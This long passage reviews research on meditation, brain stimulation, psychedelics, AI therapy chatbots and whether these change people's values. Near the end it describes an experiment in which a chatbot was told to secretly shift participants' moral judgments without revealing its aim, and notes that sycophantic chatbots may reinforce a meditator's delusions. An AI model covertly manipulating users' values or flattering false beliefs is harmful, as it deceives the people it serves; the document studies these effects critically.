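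Larger studies compare experts with other people, which raises the problem of self-selection. *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators* (2026) used data on 42 advanced meditators with about 5,500 hours of practice each, 33 novices with about 1,600, and 28 people from the local student community who had never meditated. Both groups of meditators came from yoga centres. The three groups were similar in age, education and social background, but they could still have differed in temperament before any of them began meditating. Calm people may take to meditation more readily, and people whom it bores or upsets tend to give up long before they reach 5,000 hours. The comparison could therefore exaggerate what meditation would do for the average person.

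Researchers could solve this problem by randomly assigning people to meditate or not, but they can hardly ask volunteers to meditate for 20,000 hours. A technology that produced the same states quickly would make such an experiment possible, which is one reason scientists as well as meditators want the technology.

### Ultrasound and neurofeedback

Attempts to build that technology often target the default mode network, a set of brain regions active when the mind wanders or a person thinks about herself. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices* (2026), a review of 35 studies of meditation and related practices, describes work in which experienced meditators showed less activity in two of the network's main regions. One of them, the posterior cingulate cortex, lies deep in the middle of the brain towards the back. If Anna's self-talk depends on this network, quieting it might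 give her some of what a meditator gains from years of practice.

Focused ultrasound can reach that deep without surgery. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network* (2024), Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues aimed it at the posterior cingulate of 15 healthy young people for five minutes, in 30-second bursts, and held an unplugged device to the heads of 15 others as a control. In the treated group, connections between the main parts of the default mode network weakened, and people scored higher on a mindfulness scale. They were also more likely than the control group to agree that they had "lost all sense of ego".

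These results are weaker than they sound. Mindfulness scores rose in the untreated group too, perhaps because lying still in a scanner and answering questions about mindfulness makes people more mindful. When Lord and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference in brain connections or in mindfulness. The item about ego was one of 21. Three of the 21 showed a difference, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. There was no clear difference in inner peace. Those who had noticed an effect said it was gone within about an hour.

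Lord and colleagues think the ultrasound was too weak and the groups too small, so a larger study with a stronger beam might find more. Schachtner, Dahill-Fuchel and colleagues (2026) then tested ultrasound as a treatment in *The effect of non-invasive transcranial focused ultrasound for depression*, giving 20 people with depression up to 11 sessions. There was no comparison group and everybody knew the treatment was real, so any improvement could have come from hope, attention from staff or the depression easing on its own.

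Neurofeedback depends more on the person's own effort. A volunteer might meditate in a scanner while watching a bar that falls as her posterior cingulate becomes less active, and learn by trial and error how to lower it. *Meditation and neurofeedback* (Tal, Yang and Sacchet, 2026) reviewed 30 studies with 837 participants. People learned to change the signal, but there was limited evidence that they meditated better, felt different or kept the skill without the machine. Half of the studies had 28 participants or fewer, and none followed anyone for longer than three months.

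The same gap appeared in tutoring, where students did well with a chatbot but had learned little once they lost access to it. Someone may find a way to make these states easier to reach without meditation. Better AI could help by learning which signals in a particular person's brain accompany the states she is trying to reach, but it would need honest and precise reports from her. Companies already sell headsets that record brain activity through the scalp, and Erler and Müller report critics' complaint that the makers tend to misrepresent what the headsets do for users.

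### Psychedelic drugs

Psychedelics alter the sense of self far more than ultrasound has so far. Brain scans suggest that they, like ultrasound, disrupt the default mode network. Lord and colleagues cite a study of psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", in which the people whose network changed most reported the largest changes in their sense of self.

Most large trials have tested these drugs as treatments for illness. Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Dose Psilocybin for a Treatment-Resistant Episode of Major Depression*, gave 233 patients a single dose of 25, 10 or 1 milligrams of psilocybin, with psychological support. Three weeks later, scores on a 60-point depression scale had fallen by 12 points after the highest dose and by 5.4 after the lowest. The benefit was less clear at 12 weeks. Headache, nausea and dizziness were common, and some patients in every group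 had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves.

Patients usually know when they have taken a strong dose of a psychedelic, so expectation may explain part of the difference between doses. The evidence is still better than any for ultrasound, because the trial was larger and compared the doses directly. But the trial measured relief from severe depression. A healthy person who hopes for more frequent moments of transcendence would need to know what repeated doses do over many years, and whether they also change her values. AI chemists might design drugs with fewer side effects, but they would still have to find out whether the strange and sometimes frightening experience is a side effect or the part that helps.

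### AI therapists and coaches

Amodei's fourth route needs no new biology, and researchers have tested it on more people. Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot built by Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth, was the first therapy chatbot based on generative AI to be tested in a randomised trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, describes the trial of 210 adults, recruited through social media advertisements, who had depression or an anxiety disorder or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them could use Therabot as much as they liked, while the other 104 had no access to it.

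According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), symptoms among users of the Therabot chatbot fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. The chatbot did not cause all of this improvement, since people who sign up when they feel bad often improve anyway. Comparing users with the control group accounts for that, but it cannot show whether Therabot works better than a good self-help book or a friendly conversation about something else, because the control group got neither. The researchers warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis unless a clinician is watching. Further trials of Therabot were finishing or about to start in July 2026.

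Results from other chatbots are mixed. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a system trained for mental health. Average symptoms of depression and anxiety fell considerably by the tenth week, but 57% of users belonged to a group that did not respond to treatment. The study had no control group, and the company Slingshot AI was one of the institutions behind it.

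About one in eight women have symptoms of depression during pregnancy or the months after birth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*). In a more discouraging trial, access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers over a full year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). The difference from Therabot may lie in the chatbot, the women's circumstances or the longer period. Some distress has causes that conversation does not remove, such as having to feed a baby at night. A review of the trials as a whole found a modest reduction in symptoms of depression, but the trials were too weak to show that the AI itself was responsible (Yesil, 2026, *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*).

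All of this is about reducing illness. Coaching in mindfulness comes closer to the states that interest meditators, but there is even less evidence for it. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 45 university students between an AI coach for mindfulness skills, a general chatbot and an ordinary website. Students with the coach kept up their practice in 71% of weeks, against 53% for the website and 42% for the general chatbot. Their messages also became more positive in tone than those of students using the general chatbot. With about 15 students in each group, the study shows at most that a specialised coach may help people keep practising. Ye and colleagues say they have not established any clinical benefit.

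Helping people keep meditating would still be useful. Tal and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than 55% of people who take up a meditation app still use it as intended after 30 days. A coach who notices that Anna has stopped, asks why and suggests a shorter exercise might help her more than a better theory of the default mode network.

### What more intelligence may not speed up

Amodei recognises that human trials are slow, but he blames much of the delay on treatments that barely work. It takes a huge study to show that a drug extends life by a few weeks. Approval can be quick when a treatment works very well; regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines, for example, after nine months.

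The comparison only partly fits the mind. A laboratory test can show within days whether someone has caught a virus, but awakening is supposed to be permanent, so researchers would have to wait years to find out whether it lasts. A stronger effect would let them recruit fewer people but wouldn't shorten the wait. AI might shorten it by finding an early sign in the brain that reliably predicted how people would feel ten years later, but researchers would first have to follow people for ten years to confirm that the sign was reliable.

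Researchers also have no agreed measure of awakening for trials. Buddhist schools define it differently, and brain scans have not resolved the disagreement. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (2018) summarises a meta-analysis of 78 imaging studies that found different patterns of brain activity for four common styles of meditation. The lack of a good measure matters more when AI does the research, because a capable system will find whatever raises the score. If the score came from a questionnaire about losing one's sense of ego, the system might discover a drug that leaves people confused about who they are. Amodei sees this danger in research on ageing, and thinks the most important need there may be a measure that improves only when ageing itself slows. Research on awakening needs a similar measure, but it is harder to say what that would be.

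Safety is another reason to go slowly, since meditation itself can do harm. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* (Schlosser et al., 2019) surveyed 1,232 people who meditated at least once a week. About a quarter reported particularly unpleasant experiences, such as fear or a distorted sense of self, that they thought meditation might have caused. These experiences were more common among people who had been on a retreat. The results depend on who chose to answer, and the survey left out people who had stopped meditating, including any who stopped because it had harmed them.

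*The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl et al., 2017) catalogues 59 kinds of experience, from panic and involuntary movements to a loss of the sense of self, based on interviews with about 60 Western Buddhists who had run into difficulties with meditation. Other meditators hope for some of these experiences. A woman who has prepared for years with a teacher may welcome losing her sense of self, while someone who loses it unexpectedly at work may think she is going mad.

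Technology could make this mismatch more common by producing the state without the preparation. Tal and colleagues want studies of neurofeedback to include safeguards against people advancing too early. AI coaches might provide some of the support a teacher gives, but they also bring risks. A chatbot that agrees too readily, for example, might encourage a frightened meditator to believe that the voices she hears are teachers. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but could not determine how often they occur.

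### Whether to believe the reports

Sceptics doubt that there is much here to speed up. Almost everything researchers know about these states comes from people who have given years to reaching them and have strong reasons to believe it was worthwhile. The three men in the cessation study could describe the state only afterwards, and two of them answered the questionnaire after the researchers had finished collecting data. Nobody can tell from such a report whether a man had no experience for 15 minutes or had some but formed no memory of it.

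Reports of less suffering have a similar weakness. Some people say after awakening that they used to suffer constantly without noticing, though they would have called themselves content at the time. Meditation may have revealed a discomfort that had always been there, or it may have changed how they judge their past, so that an ordinary, slightly restless afternoon now counts as suffering. Sceptics add that people who claim to be awakened often behave much as they did before, and that their insights sound more like a feeling of understanding than new knowledge.

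Awakened people might have a much better inner life without changing their habits, just as depressed people can look well from the outside. Defenders also reply that meditation was never meant to supply new facts, only to let people see more clearly what is already in front of them. But if neither behaviour nor knowledge has to change, the claim of a better inner life rests entirely on what people say about themselves. Such reports can shift easily, as in the ultrasound study, where people reported more mindfulness after five minutes with an unplugged device.

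Better tests would not rely on memory. Researchers could ask meditators about their mood at random moments over several years, starting before they take up the practice. They could also ask the meditators' spouses and colleagues, without telling them who had reported an awakening. Other people can confirm whether Anna sleeps through the night and no longer snaps at her brother.

Some meditators think the case is already strong enough to act on. They argue that awakening comes in stages and that an average person could reach the early ones with about a month of work. One advocate guesses that this would raise well-being by 1 to 20%, and that the later stages would add more. On this view, a lasting gain of that size would be remarkable for so little work, and researchers neglect awakening mainly because it sounds religious. Better methods than the traditional ones may also exist, since few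 people have looked for them with modern tools.

The percentages are personal estimates, and the idea has critics even among people who meditate. Some point out that money can already relieve a great deal of suffering caused by poverty and preventable disease. Others doubt that the field is neglected, since meditation is popular and scientists already study it. A month of work is more than many users of meditation apps manage. The experts in the jhana study had practised for thousands of hours, although they were aiming at states far beyond the early stages.

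Much therefore depends on whether technology can shorten the training. If neurofeedback or an AI coach could bring an ordinary person to a point in a month that now takes ten years to reach, and the change lasted, the advocates would have a much better case. None of the 30 neurofeedback studies followed learners long enough to find out whether any change lasted.

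## Whether meditation and psychedelics change what people value

If technology made the states of expert meditators easy to reach, people might feel better but still want the same things, or they might lose interest in some of them, as Anna lost her wish for admiration. The closest available evidence comes from people who have meditated or taken psychedelics. Most studies of them record behaviour, beliefs or personality, so researchers have to infer whether the participants' values changed.

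### Kindness after meditation

*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults. The meditation training lasted from three minutes to three months. Control groups either waited for the training or did another activity, such as watching a nature video. On all measures of kindness combined, meditators scored roughly half a standard deviation higher than controls, which puts the average meditator above about 70% of the control group. The gains were in compassion and empathy, with no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection with other people.

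Even the result for compassion is doubtful. It was statistically reliable only in trials where the meditation teacher was also a study author, and only against waiting-list control groups. An enthusiastic teacher may inspire students, or may just let them know which answers to give. The effect was about as large against active control groups, though the estimate was less certain. More fundamentally, many of these trials relied on a questionnaire about self-compassion. Someone who has spent eight weeks wishing herself well may be easier on herself without caring any more about other people.

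*Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (Berry, Hoerr and colleagues, 2020) avoided that problem by counting only what people did. Across 29 studies with 3,100 participants, mindfulness training raised helpful behaviour by about 0.43 standard deviations. People were more likely to help someone in distress, but not reliably more generous or more willing to help with practical tasks. They also showed less prejudice, contrary to the earlier review. The dependable estimates came from single sessions with a test straight afterwards, so they may reflect only a good mood rather than a change in values, which should still be visible a month later.

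Longer training provides a better test. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler et al., 2018) drew on a project with 332 participants. About half trained for nine months, and the rest for three months or not at all. Separate modules trained attention, compassion and perspective-taking, and participants completed 13 measures of prosocial behaviour at the start and after each module. The review *Spreading positive change* reports that the compassion practice increased altruistic behaviour. The kind of meditation people practise may therefore matter more than whether they meditate.

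The effects of meditation can be selective. In *A Week of Meditation Boosts Prosociality* (Bousselmi, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 2026), 97 students meditated for 45 minutes a day on five days, while 91 others attended a single talk about early humans. The meditators divided money more generously and returned more to partners who had entrusted money to them. In imagined situations, they discriminated less against Black people, but no less against smokers or people with facial scars. Perhaps meditation made the students more alert to a prejudice they already thought wrong, without changing their view of what counts as prejudice.

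However, the two groups may have differed from the start. Bousselmi and colleagues recruited the meditators first and counted only those who finished, which excluded about one in six. Students who keep five appointments may be more considerate than average. The meditators also took the tests right after their last session, so it is not known whether the effects lasted.

### Meditators' opinion of themselves

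Many teachers say that meditation quiets the ego. Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, tested this by following 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four. People showed more self-enhancement bias, the tendency to see oneself too favourably, when they answered questions after practising than when they answered without having practised. The proposed explanation is that practising any skill makes it part of who we are, and we like to think we are good at the things that define us, so someone who meditates every morning may come to think of herself as unusually humble.

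Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, repeated both experiments with 97 Canadian yoga students and 300 university students. They again found that self-enhancement rose, but did not clearly find that the practice had become more central to people's sense of self. FORRT's atlas of replications therefore lists the outcome as "mixed".

Gebauer and colleagues measured "self-enhancement" in the sense of an inflated opinion of oneself, which is a belief. In Schwartz's circle of values, the term means caring about power and success. Someone may even overrate her own kindness because kindness has become more important to her. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that meditation quiets the ego, but they don't show whether the meditators' values had changed.

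### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people before and after they attended a psychedelic ceremony. Questions included whether the mind is entirely physical and whether people can visit another realm. Respondents moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, with an effect size of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. First-time users moved further, with an effect size of 0.73 after six months. But the survey had no control group, and these comparisons use only 122 of its 866 respondents.

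Timmermann and colleagues also used a randomised trial of 59 patients with depression. Thirty received two strong doses of psilocybin, and 29 took escitalopram, a common antidepressant, for six weeks. The psilocybin group moved away from physicalism by 0.45. The escitalopram group changed by 0.2, which could easily have been chance. The difference between the groups was only just significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on the usual two-sided test.

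A larger survey found almost no such change. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin on their own. Before the experience, 24.4% called themselves non-believers, and two to three months later 25.4% did. The share of believers rose from 46.1% to 46.6%. Views on whether the mind is physical hardly changed either.

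In an earlier survey, by contrast, 36% of respondents recalled being non-believers before a psychedelic experience, and only 13% still were afterward. That survey had advertised for people whose beliefs had changed, and it relied on their memories of what they used to believe. The newer survey avoided both problems, but it also lacked a control group. Most of its participants had taken psychedelics before, and those whose beliefs had changed years earlier would have had less room to change again.

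Beliefs about which living things can be conscious did change. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that some insects can have conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38 among the 255 people who answered these questions each time. Agreement also rose for plants and fungi. This resembles Anna's discovery that fish feel pain, except that these people had no new evidence about insects. Nayak and colleagues did not ask whether people also began to care what happens to insects.

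### Personality and politics

Claims that psychedelics change people's character began with small studies. MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011) gave psilocybin to 52 volunteers and measured openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Openness rose in those who had a mystical experience, and was still higher more than a year later. Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined personality in the depression trial that Timmermann and colleagues had used. Openness rose after both psilocybin and escitalopram, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any trait. Some of the change may come from recovering from depression.

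The evidence on politics is weaker still. Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) found that seven patients with depression held less authoritarian views a week after taking psilocybin. By seven to twelve months, the drop was no longer statistically reliable. The comparison group was seven healthy people who had not taken the drug. The psychedelic researchers Matthew Johnson and David Yaden argued in Scientific American in 2020 that there was no good evidence that these drugs change people's politics or religion. Nayak and colleagues' survey supports their claim about religion.

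### Obstacles, priorities or teaching

Some of these changes are probably real, but they could have different explanations. Anna let her brother have their father's house after a treatment had quieted her self-talk. Perhaps she had always cared more about him than about the house, and the treatment left her values unchanged but reduced the pride and worry that had kept her from acting on them. Perhaps she used to care more about the house, and her priorities shifted towards other people as she became less preoccupied with herself. Or perhaps the treatment only made her calm and receptive, and she took her new values from the adviser she consulted every evening. A meditator can likewise take new values from a teacher, books or the other people on a retreat.

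An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask volunteers to rank their values and say which ones they fail to live up to. They would then give everyone psilocybin and randomly assign each person a guide who would talk about compassion, talk about personal ambition or say almost nothing.

If the drug removes obstacles to acting on one's values, people would keep their rankings and act on them more consistently, so a committed egoist would pursue self-interest more effectively. If the drug-induced state itself shifts priorities, people would rank the welfare of others higher and power lower, whichever guide they had. If the values come from the guide's teaching, people whose guides talked about ambition would leave more ambitious. The researchers would need to ask participants about their values again a year later, after they had gone back to their usual friends.

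*Minding your own business?* (Poulin et al., 2021) found that a short mindfulness exercise made people more helpful if they saw themselves as closely tied to others, and less helpful if they saw themselves as independent. This is what we would expect if meditation lets people act on values they already have, and it counts against the idea that meditation generally makes people care more about others. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers only prompted people to think of themselves in one way or the other, so the effect also depends on the setting.

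Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2024), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Ethics- Versus Wisdom-Based Mindfulness Practices*, randomly divided 41 students at a British university in China between two eight-week courses, which were identical for the first five weeks. The first course then continued with practices such as compassion, while the second taught that everything is impermanent and that people depend on one another. Students on the second course signed more charity petitions, after allowing for how much they had volunteered earlier, but the two groups were equally likely to give a charity their ticket in a raffle for 1,000 yuan. One of the researchers taught both courses, and nobody retested the students later.

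Berry and colleagues' review is the best evidence against the teaching explanation, because the courses it covered led participants to help others more without explicitly teaching ethics. However, most people who attend a mindfulness course have heard that it makes people kinder, and they may try to act that way.

The influence of other people is easier to see in beliefs about reality. Respondents in Timmermann and colleagues' survey changed their beliefs more if they had felt emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they usually conformed to their peers. In Nayak and colleagues' survey, where beliefs hardly changed, only 2 to 4% had taken psilocybin in a ceremony. The surveys also differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that company and teaching cause much of the change in belief. People may become kinder because obstacles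 to kindness are reduced or because they are taught new values, and the evidence fits either explanation. The idea that the altered state alone turns people from themselves towards others has the least support.

### Teachers who abused their students

Several inquiries have found that some teachers reputed to be awakened mistreated their students, which suggests that awakening does not reliably make people care more about others.

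Sogyal Rinpoche, who wrote *The Tibetan Book of Living and Dying*, led the international Buddhist organisation Rigpa. After eight current and former students accused him of abuse in 2017, Rigpa commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Lewis Silkin. In 2018 the firm concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that he had subjected some students to serious physical, sexual and emotional abuse. It also found that senior people in Rigpa had known of at least some of the problems and failed to act.

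Joshu Sasaki taught Zen in California for about fifty years. In January 2013 an independent council of Buddhist leaders reported that he had groped and sexually harassed female students for decades. The New York Times reported that he had asked women to show him their breasts to demonstrate "non-attachment".

Defenders of awakening can reply that these men were never awakened. They may be right, but the claim that awakening improves conduct can't be tested if people decide who was awakened only after seeing how they behaved. Experienced practitioners had accepted both men as masters, and if they were wrong, other people's judgments of who is awakened are not very reliable either.

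It is also possible that the men had profound experiences but kept their old desires. Fear and shame keep people from doing good as well as harm, so a practice that weakens these feelings could free a kind person to help others and a predatory person to exploit them. What students were taught may also have contributed. Buddhist precepts forbid sexual misconduct, but some students had learned to see a master's strangest acts as instruction, which made it harder to object.

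Power is a simpler explanation for the abuse by meditation teachers. Priests, sports coaches and professors whom nobody considered awakened have also abused people in their care. No inquiry compared meditation teachers with these groups, so we can't tell from these cases whether awakening makes abuse more or less common. They do show that a reputation for awakening doesn't guarantee decent conduct.

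### Contentment and striving

Even a harmless change could have a downside. Suppose Anna had taken her calming treatment before she discovered that Martin, the senior partner, was billing clients for work nobody had done. She might have reported him sooner, or she might have stopped minding what he did.

Critics of the contemplative ideal argue that dissatisfaction drives people to cure diseases and overthrow tyrants, and that someone at peace with the world as it is has less reason to improve it. Some experiments lend this view limited support. Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018) found that a short meditation made people less motivated to do routine tasks, although they performed just as well. In *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation* (2022), Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal found that people who had focused on their breath felt less guilty about wrongs they had done and were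 less willing to make amends.

Defenders answer that craving and caring are different. A doctor can work all night to save a patient without being tormented by the thought of failure, and may work better for it. Some meditators say people who don't worry constantly get more done because they waste less effort on fear and inner conflict. In the mid-1960s, the Vietnamese monk Thich Nhat Hanh helped found a school that trained young volunteers to rebuild villages during the war. He is a clear counterexample to the claim that meditation must make people passive, though one person's life can't show what meditation usually does.

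The guilt experiments also offer the defenders some support. People who practised loving-kindness meditation, in which they wish others well, were more willing to make amends than those who focused on their breath. Guilt and affection for the person wronged are both reasons to make amends, so a practice that removes guilt without strengthening affection could leave people calm about the harm they do.

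What Anna does depends on which of her feelings the treatment quiets. Fear for her promotion was keeping her silent, so without it she would probably report Martin. Anger on behalf of the clients was pushing her to speak, so without it she might let the matter drop. A treatment that lowers distress in general could quiet both feelings. To settle the dispute, researchers should look at what calmer people do about problems that affect only others, since most people who feel better will rate their lives more highly whether or not they still care about others.

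### From volunteers to whole populations

Almost all this evidence comes from people who chose to take part and then kept answering questions. In Nayak and colleagues' survey, 7,989 people answered at the start, and 657 supplied the before-and-after comparison on religion. More than half the people in Timmermann and colleagues' survey had a postgraduate degree, and about nine in ten were white. People who seek out a ceremony often hope it will change them, but someone who takes a calming drug on an employer's advice may have no such hope.

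Responses also vary with personality. *The Moderating Role of Personality* (2025) reports that people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and distress, had larger gains in kindness from courses that combined Buddhist ethics with teachings about the self. The average effect in one group of volunteers could therefore be wrong for a calmer or more anxious population.

Screening makes psychedelics look safer in clinical trials than they would be in general use. The depression trial that Timmermann and colleagues used excluded anyone with a personal or family history of psychosis. Simonsson, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal associations of naturalistic psychedelic use with psychotic and manic symptoms*, note that researchers know little about the risk of psychotic or manic episodes when people take psychedelics without such safeguards. A treatment that caused lasting psychosis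 in one in a thousand people would probably produce no cases in a trial of 59 patients, but it would produce 100,000 cases if 100 million people used it.

Volunteers also return to a society that has not changed. If one lawyer at Anna's firm loses interest in promotion, a colleague gets it instead and the firm stays the same. If most of the lawyers lose interest, the firm has to find other ways to reward work, and new recruits learn different ambitions. Trials that treat scattered individuals cannot measure these effects, which might be larger than the changes in any one person.

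The MYRIAD trial (2022) is one of the few large attempts to teach meditation to people who had not asked for it. Kuyken and colleagues assigned more than 80 British schools, with over 8,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, either to mindfulness lessons or to their usual classes on social and emotional skills. A year later, the pupils taught mindfulness, most of whom had hardly practised at home, had no better mental health than the others.

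## What conversations with AI already do to people's values

Most pupils in the school mindfulness trial hardly practised at home, so the lessons had little chance to change them. By contrast, more than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT alone by late 2025, many of them for advice about their own lives. Two experiments, an interview study and an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations, all published in 2026, bear on whether such use changes what people care about.

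### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 young people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot only made small talk, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. For the other four, it discussed the scene and secretly tried to change their rating.

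If someone had first rated a scene above 5, the chatbot tried to lower the rating, and if they had rated it below 5, it tried to raise it. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It had instructions to use questions and comparisons and never to reveal its aim. To make a student more lenient about the manager, it might ask what pressure he was under, or whether the firm could still reverse the promotion. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the same scenes again.

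| Average rating (1 to 9) | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed to be stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed to be more lenient (same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk (same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Pushed to be more lenient (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

The persuasive chatbot never pushed the other 21 people towards strictness, because they had rated all four of the scenes they discussed 5 or higher. Participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the influence. But nobody asked them directly, and people can like someone who they know is trying to persuade them.

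### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is about a 5, but her answers vary from day to day and today she says 3. If she rates the scene again in two weeks, she will probably give a number closer to 5, whether or not she has discussed it with anyone. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, so it nearly always pushed in the direction that ratings tend to drift on their own. The steady average for small talk doesn't rule out this drift, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would cancel out.

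Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the small-talk scenes that people had first rated above 5 from those they had rated below 5. Right after the conversations, the ratings in both groups were unchanged, while the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had moved in both directions. This is fairly good evidence that the moral conversations had an immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the follow-up, ratings of the small-talk scenes that began above 5 had fallen too (p = 0.005), as expected from regression to the mean, while the targeted ratings had barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But if the small-talk ratings fell and the targeted ones didn't, the chatbot's effect must have shrunk, and they do not report how much of it was left. An overall index of persuasion still favoured the persuasive chatbot after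 two weeks (p = 0.043). But for small-talk scenes, every rise is scored as positive and every fall as negative, so regression cancels out there too.

The abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation. It gives the largest effect size as 2.069 standard deviations, while the results section gives 2.269. The discrepancy is probably an error, and either figure is remarkably large for a few five-minute chats.

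Small talk about pets is also a poor comparison, because it gives people no reason to think about the manager again. Discussing the scene, even with a neutral partner, might have made their views more moderate. A better experiment would randomize the direction of each push, so that the chatbot sometimes had to move people away from the middle of the scale.

Even a lasting change in these ratings might not be a change in values. A student who has thought about the pressure on the manager may judge him less harshly but still care about fairness just as much. The researchers chose scenes that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the scale with only moderate confidence, so these judgments should have been easy to change. Participants also said how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Those answers did not fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued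 for strictness, they rose significantly only at the follow-up.

### Ten minutes with a neutral adviser

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly and used AI that was not supposed to persuade anyone. In a preregistered experiment, 200 American adults completed three rounds of reading a real dilemma from an online forum, writing advice to the person who posted it, and answering 19 of the 57 questions in a recent version of Schwartz's questionnaire. All three dilemmas involved a conflict between a person's own plans and their ties to others. In one, a young man cares for a younger sibling with a learning disability and pays half his family's rent, but has signed a lease two hours away.

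AI appeared only in the second round, when 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes and the other 50 read a fixed text about it written by AI. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a choice or argue for any value.

The main score was the weight people gave to the personal side of Schwartz's circle (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus the weight they gave to the social side (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the group that read the text, people's scores rose by 0.43 points after they talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini, on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. These shifts were between a third and a half of a standard deviation. After the third round, in which nobody used AI, the differences were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically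 reliable. So the shift had faded by the time people had read one more dilemma and written their advice, which took about six minutes.

The gap narrowed partly because the comparison group's score rose by about 0.11 between the second and third rounds. Over the same period, the scores of the groups that had talked to AI fell by 0.20 to 0.27.

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement. Participants' raw ratings for self-transcendence, which covers concern for others, hardly changed. Rahman and colleagues describe the result as a coordinated shift around Schwartz's circle of values, with one side rising as the other falls. But they score each value relative to a person's average answer, so some of this pattern arises because a higher rating for one value automatically lowers the scores for the rest.

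The three rival models shifted people in the same direction, which is odd because their instructions mentioned no values. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share the outlook of rich Western societies. Earlier audits have found that outlook in the models' answers, but the experiment did not test this explanation. People who talked to a model also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second round than those who read the text, so extra time to think might explain part of the effect. The researchers did not score whether the advice favoured the person's own plans, so we don't know whether talking to a model led anyone to tell the young man to move out instead of staying.

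Teng and colleagues found changes after two weeks, while Rahman and colleagues found none after a few minutes. The questions they asked may explain the difference. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenes each time, so participants could remember the conclusion they had reached about the manager. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions, so only a change in general priorities could carry over. A conclusion about one case can last a long time, as the reduced belief in conspiracy theories did after dialogues with AI. Tests that better separated values from particular conclusions found shorter-lived changes.

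Brief exercises can have longer effects on people's values when they are designed to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, that still had a detectable effect four weeks later. An AI that deliberately argued for a value might therefore affect people's values more than the neutral one they used. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may influence people for longer than other people do, because an earlier study found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. But this compares experiments that used different tasks, and Teng and colleagues did not test a human persuader.

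### When AI describes people's values to them

An AI system can also change what people believe about their own values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire. About 64% of its predictions were within one point of the person's own answer. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the one based on the AI's predictions.

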